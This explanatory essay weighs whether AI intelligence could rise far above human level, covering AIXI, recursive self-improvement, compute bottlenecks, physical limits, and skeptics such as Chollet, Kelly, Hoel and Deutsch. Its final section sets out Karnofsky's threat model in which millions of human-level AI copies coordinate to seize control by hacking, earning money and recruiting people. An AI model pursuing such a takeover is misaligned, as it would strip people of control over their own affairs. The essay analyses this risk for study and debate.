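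A toy version shows why there is a maximum. Suppose only two environments exist. Each is a game of ten rounds with a left button and a right button, and each correct press earns 0.1. In one game the left button is always correct, and its program is 2 bits long, so its weight is 1/4. In the other the right button is always correct, and its program is 3 bits long, so its weight is 1/8. An agent does not know which game it is in, so its best strategy is to press left first, because that game has more weight, and switch at once if it earns nothing. It then scores 1 in the left game and 0.9 in the right one, and its intelligence is 1/4 × 1 + 1/8 × 0.9 = 0.3625. No agent can score higher, because the first press is always a guess. A slower learner that needs three failures before it switches gets 0.3375, and an agent that always presses left gets 0.25.

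The full measure works the same way with infinitely many environments. Rewards never exceed 1 and the weights add up to no more than 1, so no agent can score above 1. An imaginary agent called AIXI gets the highest score. At every step, it considers all the environments that fit what it has observed so far, weights them by simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

Nobody can build AIXI, because that would require determining which of infinitely many programs reproduce its observations. Some programs run forever without producing an answer, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all of them. A real machine can approach AIXI's choices by running more programs for longer, but it can never be sure of matching them. According to Hutter, intelligence has an upper bound that nothing in a computable universe can reach.

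In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) argues from physics that a machine, however intelligent, can compute only what can be computed by a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Quantum computers would solve some problems much faster, but an ordinary computer could solve the same problems given enough time. This limit also applies to human brains, so it gives no reason to think that machines will stop at human level.

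The proof that a maximum exists also doesn't show how close people are to it. In the toy version, the slow learner has 93 per cent of the highest possible score. With more demanding environments, its share might be a tiny fraction of one per cent, and the same proof would hold. We can't compare the human score with AIXI's because nobody can compute either one.

Hutter thinks there are no good arguments for placing humans near the top of what biology allows, and even less reason to place them near the top of what computers allow. People are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs than worms, and he finds it plausible by extrapolation that much more intelligent machines are possible. But he hesitates, because behaviour that people once called irrational often makes sense when one knows what the person was trying to achieve. Humans may therefore be better at reaching their goals than they look.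 This is a fair warning about judging other people's choices, but it does little to show that humans are near the ceiling. Anyone's behaviour can look optimal if we are free enough to reinterpret their goals, even that of a doctor who misses a treatable cancer by mistake.

Hutter adds that if humans were close to the maximum, they could record what a society of superintelligent machines did, play it back in slow motion and understand it. He considers that unlikely. He is also unsure whether the progress he expects beyond the human level would count as an "intelligence explosion".

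### Limits that need not be near humans

Chalmers treats the height of the ceiling as one of many possible obstacles to a singularity, which Hutter summarises in three groups. Structural obstacles include a ceiling, diminishing returns, and getting stuck at a level that no small change can improve on. Manifestation obstacles include disasters, a decision to prevent the technology, and unwillingness to develop it. Correlation obstacles arise if the abilities that machines improve have little connection with the ones that matter. Both thought that unwillingness was the obstacle most likely to prevent a singularity, though they did not think it very likely to do so. On their view, whether AI gets far above the human level depends more on what people choose to do than on where the ceiling is.

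Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, approaches the question through research on human experts. He treats intelligence as the ability to learn, from small amounts of data, which actions will best further one's goals. Psychologists have found that experts rarely compare long lists of options. They recognise a situation from experience and see what to do. Sotala describes a fire lieutenant whose crew sprayed water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The room was oddly quiet and hotter than it should have been. The lieutenant sensed that something was wrong and ordered everyone out just before the floor collapsed into a burning basement he did not know about.

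People build this kind of judgement through practice with feedback. Weather forecasters, chess masters and livestock judges become good because they repeat the same task and soon learn whether they were right. Stockbrokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists get much poorer feedback, and research cited by Sotala lists them among the professions that perform badly. So how good human experts get depends partly on how much useful practice fits into a working life. A machine that can practise for the equivalent of thousands of years should do better wherever feedback is plentiful. More practice would not help it where feedback is poor, until it found a better source of information.

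Sotala concedes that prediction has real limits, some of them due to chaotic systems such as the weather, but replies that humans need not be particularly close to those limits. He concludes that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence, and that we cannot rule out this happening in a fairly short time.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the same view in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page that accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that intelligence is not a single quantity, that more of it may not always bring more power, and that AI may run into bottlenecks and plateaus, but they deny that AI will "conveniently hit a wall close to the human capability range". They point out that human intelligence also has many limitations, yet it took people to the Moon and left chimpanzees far behind.

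Proponents of a high ceiling argue that if the limits on machines have nothing to do with humans, it would be surprising for those limits to fall just above human level. That is a good reason not to assume a low ceiling, but it depends on the two being unrelated. Today's AI systems learn largely from text that people wrote, which might tie the level they can reach to what people know. Some critics, including François Chollet, also argue that human intelligence is already close to optimal in important respects. If so, a ceiling near human level would not be a coincidence.

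### Whether AI development could get that far

A theoretical ceiling high above us would matter little if AI development stalled soon after passing the human level. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has made the most detailed case for doubting the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that the hypothesis requires growth to stay exponential or faster through many rounds of self-improvement, and that nobody has given strong evidence that it would. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and he does not claim that the hypothesis is physically impossible.

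Fast growth often slows. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model published in 1960 extended the trend to an infinite population in 2026. Forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

Thorstad expects AI research to slow partly because good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easily caught fish go first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Computer chips kept doubling in power between 1971 and 2014, but by the end each doubling took about eighteen times as much research effort as at the start. Thorstad adds that replacing human researchers with AI would not help much, because the difficulty is in the problems themselves.

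This counts against one of Bostrom's arguments. Bostrom describes growth in intelligence as the effort put into improving a system divided by "recalcitrance", meaning how hard the system is to improve. In one of his models, recalcitrance falls as the system becomes more intelligent. He supports this by assuming that computing power doubled every eighteen months while research effort stayed roughly constant. In a 2022 version of his paper, Thorstad answers that research effort was not constant and that doubling the hardware does not double the intelligence. The history of computing therefore suggests that recalcitrance has been rising.

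### Feedback in AI research

Rising difficulty does not settle the matter, because AI that does AI research adds to the effort as well as to the results, and the outcome depends on which grows faster. Suppose AI does all the research on its own software, its research output is proportional to its ability, and its ability takes a year to double the first time. The outcome then depends on how many times its ability doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. The numbers below are illustrative and ignore any ceiling.

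| Doublings in ability per doubling of research effort | Time for each new doubling | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice the previous one | About 1,000 years |
| 0.8 | 19% longer than the previous one | About 25 years |
| 1 | The same as the previous one | About 10 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter than the previous one | About 3.3 years |

Above 1, growth accelerates until something stops it. Below 1, Thorstad is right that there is no explosion, but at 0.8 a thousandfold gain still takes only a quarter of a century. Even at 0.5, where ability rises by the same amount each year, the model sets no ceiling. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) gets similar steady growth by assuming that recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, and he concludes that the risk of catastrophe would be much lower. He is right that the risk would be less sudden, but slow growth proves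 little about whether AI eventually gets far above the human level.

In 2012 Hutter thought an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware was implausible, even with better algorithms. Forethought, a research organisation, disagrees in a report on whether automated AI research could cause a "software intelligence explosion". Forethought finds that AI software is probably improving faster than the research effort behind it is growing, which corresponds to a value above 1 in the table. If that continued once AI could do all the research, AI systems might improve dramatically within months without any new chips. Forethought accepts that a shortage of computing power for experiments and the months needed to train each new system would slow this down.

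*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how strong the feedback is at present. It represents AI progress as a set of loops and multiplies the elasticities around each one, an elasticity being the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1 per cent. If, for example, a 1 per cent gain in AI ability speeds up research by 0.4 per cent, and 1 per cent more research raises ability by 1.5 per cent, the product is 0.6, so each gain leads to a smaller one and the effect dies away. The paper's back-of-the-envelope calculation suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, although they seem to be getting stronger.

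This doesn't contradict Forethought's finding, since people still do much of the research today and Forethought considers a time when they do none of it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff used chatbots for short pieces of code between 2023 and 2025, and then coding agents that could write and edit entire files. But writing code is only one part of research. Cunningham and colleagues allow that AI could become very good at the tests used in AI research without improving much at other valuable work. This would be an example of what Chalmers calls a correlation obstacle.

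Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the paper, discussed its limits in a note for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026). They call their estimates "very loose" and say the most uncertain link is the extent to which more capable AI would speed up progress in algorithms. They list several things that might cause an acceleration to peter out, including shortages of data and computing power, but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They conclude that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

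### Bottlenecks

Thorstad next objects that a single obstacle can hold up a whole process. If nine tenths of a program's running time can shrink to almost nothing but the last tenth cannot shrink at all, the program becomes at most ten times faster. AI research might be similar, because thinking could speed up while mining, factory building and power generation do not.

The disputed bottleneck in AI research is computing power for experiments. Millions of AI researchers could make rapid progress on existing hardware if they can make do with fewer or smaller experiments, but most would be waiting for chips if every idea needs a large one. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far researchers can substitute for computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Whitfill later wrote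 in the METR note that this bottleneck remained possible but unproven.

Benthall looks for bottlenecks in prediction, which he regards as an essential part of intelligence. A machine can improve its predictions by calculating more accurately, until its calculations are perfect, or faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It can improve the assumptions it started with only by learning from data. Benthall sets no limit on how much data it can gather, but gathering more requires interacting with the outside world. A machine that only rewrote its own code would therefore soon stop getting better at prediction.

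This is a sound argument against the idea that an AI could reach superintelligence by thinking in isolation. It has less force against actual AI development, because companies keep supplying new chips and data. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the total stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022.

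### The distance to physical limits

Such growth cannot go on for ever. Thorstad's remaining objections concern its physical limits and what more computing power can achieve. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips that use more energy are liable to overheat, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates how much further AI can progress. It measures progress in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in software.

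- **Chip technology** has room for about six orders of magnitude. Today's chips perform about 10¹³ operations per joule of energy. Landauer's limit, a law of physics about the energy needed to erase information, would allow about 3 × 10¹⁹. Present methods could achieve only about two of the six.
- **Chip production** has room for about five, if AI's share of the world's electricity grew a hundredfold and solar power on Earth multiplied the supply by about 3,000. Capturing all the sun's energy would add nine more.
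- **Software** has room for about twelve. A person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations in the brain, and Forethought assumed that a future model, GPT-6, would need 10²⁹ for its training. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore save five orders of magnitude. Forethought adds between four and ten more for better learning material and better algorithms than the brain's, and takes the midpoint of the total.

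Together these come to about 23 orders of magnitude using energy captured on Earth. The physical limits of computing are therefore far off, and the end of one chipmaking method is a poor guide to where they are. The software figure is much weaker evidence. More than half of it comes from assuming that learners much better than the human brain are possible, which is what believers in a low ceiling deny. Without that assumption the total is 16 orders of magnitude, which would describe machines that learn as efficiently as people but have enormously more computing power.

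Effective compute is also not the same as intelligence. Thorstad points out that the number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research on chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and models of oil reservoirs, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If each tenfold increase in compute brings the same fixed improvement, an increase of 23 orders of magnitude would bring 23 of those improvements, and the total gain would depend on the size of each one.

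The results for chess and Go show that a step can be large. Ratings in both games are logarithmic, so a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one and a lead of 800 about a hundred to one. A program whose rating rises in a straight line therefore multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent with every step. The measures for weather forecasting, protein folding and oil reservoirs are not ratings against an opponent, so Thorstad's objection still applies to them. A forecast that is right one day further ahead is useful, but getting it may take a great deal of computing power.

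### Slow growth and the argument from ignorance

Thorstad says that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and that people should put a low credence in the singularity hypothesis until they have it. That is reasonable for a claim that AI will become thousands of times more intelligent within months or a few years. But the argument from ignorance requires only a fair chance that AI gets far enough above the human level to be dangerous, at whatever speed. Thorstad calculates that intelligence would grow a thousandfold in twenty years if it doubled every two years. He uses this to show how far such growth falls short of an explosion, but it may still worry people who are thinking about the world their children will live in.

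His doubts still reduce the expected harm. A reader who accepts them might cut the chance of reaching a dangerous level in the worked example above from 25 per cent to 2.5 per cent, and the far-ceiling case would then add a tenth as much to the total. Slower growth would also give people more time to notice and correct problems, so a dangerous level of AI might be less likely to lead to catastrophe.

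## The view that the ceiling is close to human level

Thorstad doubts that AI can improve fast enough for an intelligence explosion, but he does not say that people are near the ceiling. Holders of the near-ceiling view think people already do the central part of thinking, such as grasping a new idea from a few examples, about as well as anything could. Someone who is sure of this can put nearly all their credence on a low ceiling, so uncertainty about the ceiling adds little to the expected harm. The arguments for this view draw on biology, the theory of computation and a definition of intelligence, but several show only that intelligence has a limit somewhere.

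### Intelligence as efficiency

The most developed version comes from François Chollet, the AI researcher who created Keras, a widely used tool for building neural networks. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, looked for a definition that would allow fair comparisons between machines and people. He rejected skill as the measure, because a programmer can give a machine almost any level of skill at one task by supplying enough built-in knowledge or practice. He defined intelligence instead as the efficiency with which a system turns knowledge and experience into new skills. Leaving out the weights he gives to different tasks, his formula is roughly:

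intelligence = average over many tasks of [difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)]

Difficulty here means how far the task differs from anything the system has seen. Suppose a new card game has a difficulty of 10. A person who knows similar games (prior knowledge 3) learns it in a few hands (experience 2) and scores 10/(3 + 2) = 2. A program that starts with no knowledge and needs a huge number of hands (experience 100) scores 10/(0 + 100) = 0.1. Both end up playing equally well, but by this definition the person is twenty times as intelligent.

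Efficiency of this kind has an upper limit, because no learner can do a task without the information it requires. Someone identifying a number between 1 and 1,000,000 by asking yes-or-no questions can halve the range each time and finish within 20 questions. No mind can guarantee to finish in fewer, so anyone who knows this method is at the ceiling. A person who asks about one number at a time might need 999,999 questions. The ceiling is the same for both people, so we cannot infer from its existence whether human scientists are close to it or far below it.

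The evidence that people are close to the limit of intelligence mostly shows that they learn from much less experience than machines do. *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022) gives the example of OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2. The program needed 45,000 years of game time, while professional players spend less than ten years on the game. It beat human players at first, but a few days later people had practiced enough to beat it.

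This shows that people were far better learners than one program, which could have been very far from the optimum. The comparison also favors the players, who came to the game with good eyesight, a language, and years of experience with other games. Chollet's formula lowers their score for that prior knowledge, but nobody knows how to measure the part that evolution built into the brain.

### The ball comparison

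Chollet returned to the subject in March 2026, in social media posts that the economist Noah Smith discusses in his newsletter, Noahpinion. Chollet complained that people imagine intelligence as a quantity like height, with no upper limit, and talk about a future AI with an IQ of 10,000. He thinks increasing intelligence is less like making a tower taller and more like "making the ball rounder". Once the ball is almost a sphere, any further improvement is marginal.

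The closer something is to an optimum, the less it can still improve. Roundness is an example. One standard measure compares a shape's surface area with that of a sphere of the same volume. A cube scores 0.81, a football made of flat pentagons and hexagons scores 0.97, and a sphere scores 1. Going from the cube to the football gains 0.16, but no further change can gain more than about 0.03. This example doesn't help to establish that human intelligence is similarly close to its ceiling.

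Chollet says that intelligent individuals are not quite at the optimum, and that machines will have many other advantages, mostly because they lack biological bottlenecks. He lists faster processing, unlimited working memory, and unlimited long-term memory with perfect recall. He treats these as separate from intelligence and argues that people can get most of them from external tools. His view therefore allows for machines that greatly outperform an unaided person.

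Smith had suggested something similar a year earlier. He thought people might be near the theoretical maximum at a few things, such as extracting patterns from sparse data and using them to make judgements. This would explain why the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics but like a fairly clever ordinary person when he recommends a restaurant. The example offers some support for this view, but choosing a restaurant may also leave little room for expertise.

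The claim is difficult to test directly. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* takes the optimum for learning to be Solomonoff induction, the method of prediction behind Hutter's AIXI. Like AIXI itself, Solomonoff induction can't be computed, which makes it hard to compare people with this optimum.

On particular problems we can check people's answers against the correct one, and people do not always do well. In 1978 Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys told 60 staff and students at Harvard Medical School about a disease that affects one person in a thousand and a test that wrongly gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. They then asked how likely it is that someone who tests positive has the disease. The respondents had all the information they needed, but only 11 of the 60 gave the right answer, which is about 2 per cent. The most common answer was 95 per cent.

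An improvement near the optimum may also have more than marginal effects. Smith, making a different point, mentions the mirrors that the German company Zeiss makes for chipmaking machines. If one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Manufacturers could not make the most advanced chips with an ordinary mirror, even though it is very smooth by everyday standards. Whether the last few per cent of intelligence matter in a similar way depends on the task, and Chollet's comparison does not settle this.

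### Whether tools make up the difference

A doctor with a pencil and the right formula gets the disease problem right, which supports Chollet's point about external tools, but Towell thinks that point is the weakest part of Chollet's argument. A notebook lets people store more, but they can still consider only about seven items at once. Someone who writes down 500 variables has to examine their relationships a few at a time and may miss patterns that involve all of them.

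A small example shows that such patterns exist. Suppose a machine sets eight switches at random, except that the number switched on is always even. Any seven of the switches will look random, and the pattern appears only when all eight are considered together. With 500 switches, there are about 1.5 million billion groups of seven, and none of them would reveal the pattern.

But people can find this pattern by counting the switches that are on and noticing that the total is always even, which reduces eight facts to one. Much of mathematics consists of such reductions, so Towell is wrong to treat tools as mere storage. His argument is stronger where no short summary exists. His main example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins, whose thousands of parts affect one another at once. Biologists with supercomputers had worked on that problem for decades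 without solving it.

Smith similarly suggests that there may be "cloud laws", regularities that a machine can use but that are too complicated for a person to grasp or explain. Researchers spent decades looking for simple principles behind human language and made little progress. Then AI systems learned to write fluently, though nobody could say what rules they follow. Nobody knows how many such laws there are, but Smith wonders whether economics or the behaviour of plasmas might have them. If so, he thinks, Chollet is wrong to expect groups of people with conventional computers to match AI at science, because people can share only what they can put into words.

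Chollet can answer that AlphaFold is a tool that people built and use. It also learned from a very large number of protein structures worked out by experiment, so his definition gives it little credit for intelligence. Both points are fair, but they matter less when judging the danger. A machine that learns inefficiently could still do harm with what it has learned. And if AI counts as one of humanity's tools, the claim that people can keep up with machines by using tools depends on those tools doing what people want. Towell adds that people cannot follow AlphaFold's reasoning. They can check its answers in a laboratory, but he expects checking to be much harder with a system that gives advice on everything.

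Towell agrees with Chollet that people learn from few examples almost as efficiently as possible. He cites their scores of about 85 per cent on ARC, a set of visual puzzles that Chollet designed to test this ability, and says AI systems do much worse. That comparison is out of date, because Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has since scored 98 per cent on the original puzzles, a result verified by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests. In a newer version, ARC-AGI-3, players have to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. People solve all of them, while the best AI system scored 62.7 per cent on the foundation's standard set-up in September 2026. People may still learn new games more efficiently, but their lead has changed too quickly to indicate a permanent limit.

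### Civilisation and the single mind

Chollet argued in an earlier essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), that the environment limits what any mind can do. A human brain placed in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read. People with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world or solve most of its problems. He concluded that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, tools and institutions, and that civilisation, rather than any single mind, will create superhuman AI.

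The Conversation's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, published in February 2026, applies the same idea to current systems. AI companies compare their models with individuals, whereas science depends on shared language, peer review and knowledge built up over generations. Groups that communicate well and contain a variety of perspectives can outperform their best members. This is a good reason to compare AI with humanity as a whole. It suggests that individuals are weak and that cooperation adds a great deal, but neither point implies a low ceiling for machines. The article says that AI systems process information in isolation, but developers already run groups of AI agents that divide up tasks and share their results.

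In 2017, Yudkowsky answered Chollet's essay in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. He agreed that every mind needs some experience of its environment but denied that it must need a lot. He suggested that an AI might take three days to learn to control an octopus's body, and he did not find that delay reassuring.

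He also objected to using the most intelligent people as a guide to what is possible, because all human brains have much the same design and are roughly the same size. Even the cleverest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, but that did not mean no primate could reach the Moon. His main example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Starting from the rules alone, it took three days to surpass the knowledge that human players had built up over many generations.

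AlphaGo Zero shows that a single system can overtake a whole human tradition. It is weaker evidence about science, where the quick feedback that Sotala's experts rely on is harder to get. The result of a Go game is clear as soon as the game ends, but testing whether a drug works means waiting to see whether patients get better. Yudkowsky asked why general reasoning should be out of reach of self-teaching and said he saw no sharp distinction, but the difference in degree is large.

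Yudkowsky's other example is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, beat thousands of people who discussed their moves on an online forum under the guidance of four strong players. Yudkowsky blamed the slowness of human speech, which prevents a thousand brains from working as one brain a thousand times the size. The game counts against the assumption that a single mind can never beat a large, organised group, though one game proves little and chess may reward individual brilliance more than science does.

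### Limits that could be anywhere

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, argued for the near-ceiling view differently in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a widely read 2017 essay in The Technium. He pointed out that temperature, speed and every other physical quantity appear to be finite, and inferred that intelligence is too. He then asked, "what evidence do we have that the limit is not us?"

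His examples support the inference that intelligence has a limit, but not that the limit is close to human level. A champion sprinter reaches about 12 metres per second, and light travels 25 million times faster. The human body is at about 310 kelvin, and the centre of the Sun is at about 15 million. Speed and temperature each have a maximum, and humans are far below both. His question about evidence is fair, but it applies equally to the claim that the limit is close. The limit isn't likely to be close just because nobody has shown that it is far away.

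Kelly also denies that "smarter than humans" means anything, because he regards intelligence as a collection of abilities that differ between species. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but we do not call it superhuman. He expects machines to be different from people rather than above them, and doubts that any single machine will ever do everything better than we do. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) also reject a single scale of intelligence. They expect AI to be superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others.

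Today's AI systems fit this description well. But a machine with uneven abilities could still be dangerous if it were far better than people at, say, planning, persuasion and programming. A group of specialised systems could also cover one another's weaknesses, and Kelly expects designers to combine different kinds of thinking into larger "societies of mind". If there is no single scale of intelligence, people cannot be at the top of it, so this part of his case is hard to reconcile with his suggestion that the limit might be us.

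The novelist Hugh Howey asks in *Is Intelligence Asymptotic?* whether intelligence levels off. He observes that chess programs, after overtaking people, improved more slowly as their ratings passed 3,500, and he puts the limit for humans at about 3,000. But a lead of 500 points means odds of about 18 to 1 in favor of the stronger player, and no human has reached even 2,900. Chess also has a best possible way to play, so programs were bound to level off eventually.

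Howey expects machines to reach a limit "at some multiple beyond us", though he is sometimes grouped with those who place the ceiling near human level. If AI followed the pattern of chess in every field, it would level off where the best human would almost never win.

Morning Coffee's *Will AIs Exceed Human Intelligence?* (2026) attributes the expectation of a plateau at the human level to the same vanity that once led people to place the Earth at the centre of the universe. Vanity may explain why some people find the idea attractive, but that is not evidence against Chollet, who has a specific reason for thinking that human learning is unusually efficient.

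### Gains in one ability at the cost of another

In an essay (first published in 2017 and later updated) in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that the limit should be low because a mind can improve at some tasks only by getting worse at others. He compares superintelligence to an organism that is fitter than every other species in every environment. It would have to resist heat better than the bacteria in deep-sea vents, multiply faster than any bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Evolution could not produce such an organism, even though we can describe it.

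Hoel's claim is about the level of intelligence that can be reached, not the theoretical ceiling. He thinks every human would do badly on Hutter and Legg's measure, because people are terrible at most possible problems, such as finding two pixels of exactly the same colour on a television screen. He can imagine a system that did well on nearly everything, but he thinks nobody could build one.

He takes his principle from the "no free lunch" theorems in mathematics, which Chollet also cited in 2017. They show that no method of solving problems beats any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems. For example, suppose someone tries to predict the last of three coin tosses from the first two, and all eight possible sequences are equally likely. The rule "after two heads, expect another" is right for one of the two sequences that begin with two heads and wrong for the other.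 Every other rule does equally well, because the first two tosses contain no information about the third.

Our world has patterns, and some methods are better than others at finding them. Yudkowsky illustrates this with predictions about a coin that may be biased. One rule always gives heads a probability of 0.73, which is perfect for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time and poor for most others. A more general rule, from the mathematician Laplace, adjusts to the results. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next head a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). After 150 heads and 75 tails, this is 151/227, or about two thirds. Laplace's rule soon does nearly as well as the fixed rule on the 73% coin, and much better on most others.

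A person is more general than Laplace's rule. If the coin alternates between heads and tails, the rule keeps giving a probability near one half, while a person notices the pattern and predicts nearly every toss. Each increase in generality loses a little accuracy in special cases and gains a lot elsewhere. The theorems therefore allow more general predictors a large advantage in the actual world, and they don't rule out predictors more general than people.

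Hoel knows that the theorems treat all possible worlds alike, and says he would rather rest his case on a broader principle drawn from evolution and engineering than on the mathematics. His evidence included a study by the AI researcher Julian Togelius in which no program did well across a range of computer games. Hoel has since acknowledged that single AI systems now perform well on many tasks, and he expects human-level general AI within his lifetime, but he still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

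A reader of his essay replied that people are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, despite any trade-offs both face. Trade-offs determine how a mind divides its resources among different abilities, but not how many resources it has. For example, if a human brain splits 10 units of resources equally between two abilities, it can raise one to 6 only by cutting the other to 4. A machine with 1,000 units faces the same trade-off but can give each ability 500.

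*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* argues that many of the brain's trade-offs come from its materials and its history. Smaller and more tightly packed nerve cells seem to help people process complex information, but the cells can't shrink much further before they start to fire at random. Brains also have to keep a body alive and manage relationships within a group, so evolution favored being liked as well as being right. A machine built to solve problems could do without many of these functions, and might switch between styles of thinking to suit the task.

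The essay also disputes that human abilities generally trade off against each other. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and savants, who have one extraordinary skill, do not always have an accompanying disability. If people were at a limit, we would expect gains in one ability to come regularly with losses in another.

Hoel argues more convincingly that a system designed for one task will usually beat a general one that uses the same resources. But to count as superintelligent, a machine only has to beat the best people, who are also generalists, at nearly all the cognitive work that matters. It does not have to beat every specialised machine at its own task.

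### Minds that can understand anything

The physicist David Deutsch reaches the near-ceiling view from a more optimistic direction in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). A simple calculator can do only certain sums, whereas an ordinary computer can carry out any computation if it has enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks minds made a similar jump. Other animals have a fixed repertoire, but people can create explanations. He calls people "universal explainers" because, he argues, a mind that can create explanations can in principle understand anything that has one.

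On this view, nothing could be as far above us as we are above a dog, because there is no higher kind of understanding than ours. A machine could think faster or remember more, but people can use computers to add speed and memory. Deutsch considers it close to a belief in the supernatural to claim that some truths can be explained but are forever beyond human minds.

Unlike most of the other arguments, this one would place a ceiling exactly at the human level if it worked. But the ceiling would apply to what a mind can understand given unlimited time. As Kelly objects when discussing computers, the proof that all computers are equivalent assumes infinite time and memory, and in the real world a difference in speed can be a matter of life and death. A person with pencil and paper could in principle perform every step that a supercomputer performs in one second, but at one step a second, those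 10¹⁸ steps would take more than twice the age of the universe.

Even simple mathematics can produce arguments that no unaided person could follow from beginning to end. In 2016 three computer scientists used a supercomputer to settle a question about colouring the whole numbers, and the proof took up 200 terabytes. Reading it at a page a minute, without sleeping, would take about 190,000 years. Deutsch could reply that a person understands the result by understanding the program that checked it. That is reasonable for mathematics, where a short program can verify a long proof, but a general facing a cleverer opponent has no such program.

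Nobody has proved Deutsch's view that people are universal, meaning that human minds can grasp every explanation. The history of science offers some support for it, since people have come to understand quantum physics and the chemistry of stars with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. But if some ideas were beyond us, we might not know it.

### Many copies of an expert

Chollet and Deutsch both accept that machines could be faster than people and have better memories. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that such advantages would be dangerous enough. He asked what would happen if there were a great many AI systems that were only about as capable as people, setting aside the idea of a superintelligence that invents weapons nobody has thought of.

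Karnofsky's calculation starts from the fact that training an AI system takes far more computing power than running one. Whoever trained the first human-level system would therefore have the hardware to run a very large number of copies. He estimated that the computing power used for training could run several hundred million copies for about a year. Assuming about 10³⁰ operations for training and 10¹⁴ operations per second for each copy gives a result of this size. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so each copy would use 3.2 × 10²¹ operations, and 10³⁰ divided by that is about 300 million.

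This early estimate predates ChatGPT, and the answer depends heavily on the assumptions. The alternatives in this table are illustrative.

| Operations to train the system | Operations per second to run one copy | Copies that could run for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | About 300 million |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁶ | About 3 million |
| 10²⁷ | 10¹⁴ | About 300,000 |
| 10²⁷ | 10¹⁶ | About 3,000 |

Three thousand experts would make up a medium-sized company, and 300 million would roughly equal the population of the United States. Since 2022, developers have also begun to let AI systems reason at length before answering, which makes each copy more expensive to run. But a copy running nonstop works about 8,800 hours a year, more than four times as long as a full-time employee, and its owners can buy more hardware.

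Karnofsky thought that such a population, if it shared the aim of taking control, could hack computer systems, earn money, and pay or persuade people to do physical work. Smith applies the same reasoning more hopefully. He expects large economic gains even if no machine is ever much more intelligent than a person, because companies can add AI workers by building data centres. One of his examples is refining rare earth metals, which depends on thousands of small tricks that Chinese companies took forty years to learn. AI that monitored a refinery through sensors might work out similar tricks much faster, because it could process more data than any person.

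Hutter's doubts about large groups suggest that copies may have less combined ability than their number implies. Suppose that 101 advisers each have a 60 per cent chance of being right about a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent, a majority vote will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If they are identical copies that all make the same mistakes, the vote will be right 60 per cent of the time, the same as a single adviser. Copies can still divide up work that would take one of them years, and they can exchange information much faster than the players who lost to Kasparov. But they would lack the variety that makes human groups effective.

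The need for contact with the physical world, which Benthall stressed, could also hold them back. Reed (2026) writes in *The Goodhart Singularity* that the AI industry has concentrated on programming and AI research in the hope that general superintelligence will follow. He objects that general ability requires slow, sequential experience of the real world. This objection is stronger against predictions of rapid scientific progress than against Karnofsky's scenario, because computer crime, fraud and persuasion require little physical experimentation.

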